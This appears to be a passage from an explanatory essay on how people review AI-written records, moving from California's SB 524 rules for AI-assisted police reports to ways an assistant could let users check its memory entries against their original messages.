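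The law also requires a notice on every page. LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025) gives the wording as "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." If the road-sign result carries over, the notice will do little to protect a reader's memory. The saved draft is more useful, because a court can compare it with the final report. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported the law, argues that judges and defence lawyers need the draft to see which parts the officer wrote. Two police organisations opposed the bill.

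An earlier version of the bill would have required a record of every change to the report and who made it. The final law requires a narrower audit trail. Comparing the AI's draft with the final report still shows what changed, but not whether the officer checked the sentences that stayed the same. An unchanged sentence could mean that the officer remembered the event that way, accepted the AI's version of it, or never read that far.

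An assistant could keep the same kind of evidence by storing its first version of a memory entry alongside the user's correction. It could also record which original messages the user opened during the review. That would show whether the user had compared an entry with their own words or only approved it, but it would require keeping more data about them.

### Approving, confirming and comparing

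An assistant can ask a user to approve a whole summary, to confirm one statement at a time, or to compare each claim with the original words. None of the experiments above compared all three. Spearing and colleagues came closest, with people searching a report for errors, which is a careful way of reviewing the whole text, and watching the footage, which is a way of checking the source.

The table applies the three methods to errors in the running example. Its entries are predictions from the evidence above, not test results.

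| Error in the record | Approving the summary | Confirming each statement | Comparing with the full message |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Might" has become "will" | Easy to overlook | Depends on memory of the wording | Visible |
| The ban on contacting recruiters is missing | Easy to overlook | No statement to reject | Visible beside the claim about the job |
| The assistant's offer appears as the user's request | Depends on memory of who suggested it | Depends on memory of who suggested it | Visible from the speaker label |

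Confirming statements one at a time should at least stop a user from skimming past an error, but the user still has to remember what they said. Let a be the probability that a user accepts any one wrong statement, and k the number of wrong statements in the record. If each decision is independent, the probability that at least one error survives is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ.

At the 39% acceptance rate in *Self-delivered misinformation*, the chance of accepting at least one of three errors would be 77% if each were accepted independently, close to the 72% of participants who accepted at least one altered answer. A user who reviews a long memory page with several errors, relying only on recall, would therefore probably miss at least one, even if they caught most. The acceptance rate for real memory entries could be much lower or higher, because the altered answers in the study were marks on a scale rather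 than sentences.

Showing users their original words next to the record removes most of the need to rely on memory. This works best if they see the whole message, just as a quotation check needs the whole turn. The software should also copy the message from the log rather than have a model retype it. However, comparing the two versions takes longer, and someone faced with 50 pairs of sentences may start approving them without reading. In *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, some doctors dealt with the burden of editing by using AI drafts only for the sections they considered reliable.

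To catch omissions, a checker needs to start from the conversation. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges detected missing details in medical notes little better than chance. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but no method came close to solving the problem. The study tested models, but working in the same order might also help people. For instance, a user could review the sentences in the conversation that no memory entry quotes.

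The road-sign experiment also gives a reason to ask the user before showing the assistant's version. Before acting on an entry about recruiters, the assistant could ask, "What would you like me to do about recruiters?" An open question can't suggest a wrong answer, and it reveals whether the user has changed their mind since June. If the reply conflicts with the entry, the assistant can show the original message with its date. The log is better evidence of what the user typed in June, but the assistant should follow what the user wants now.
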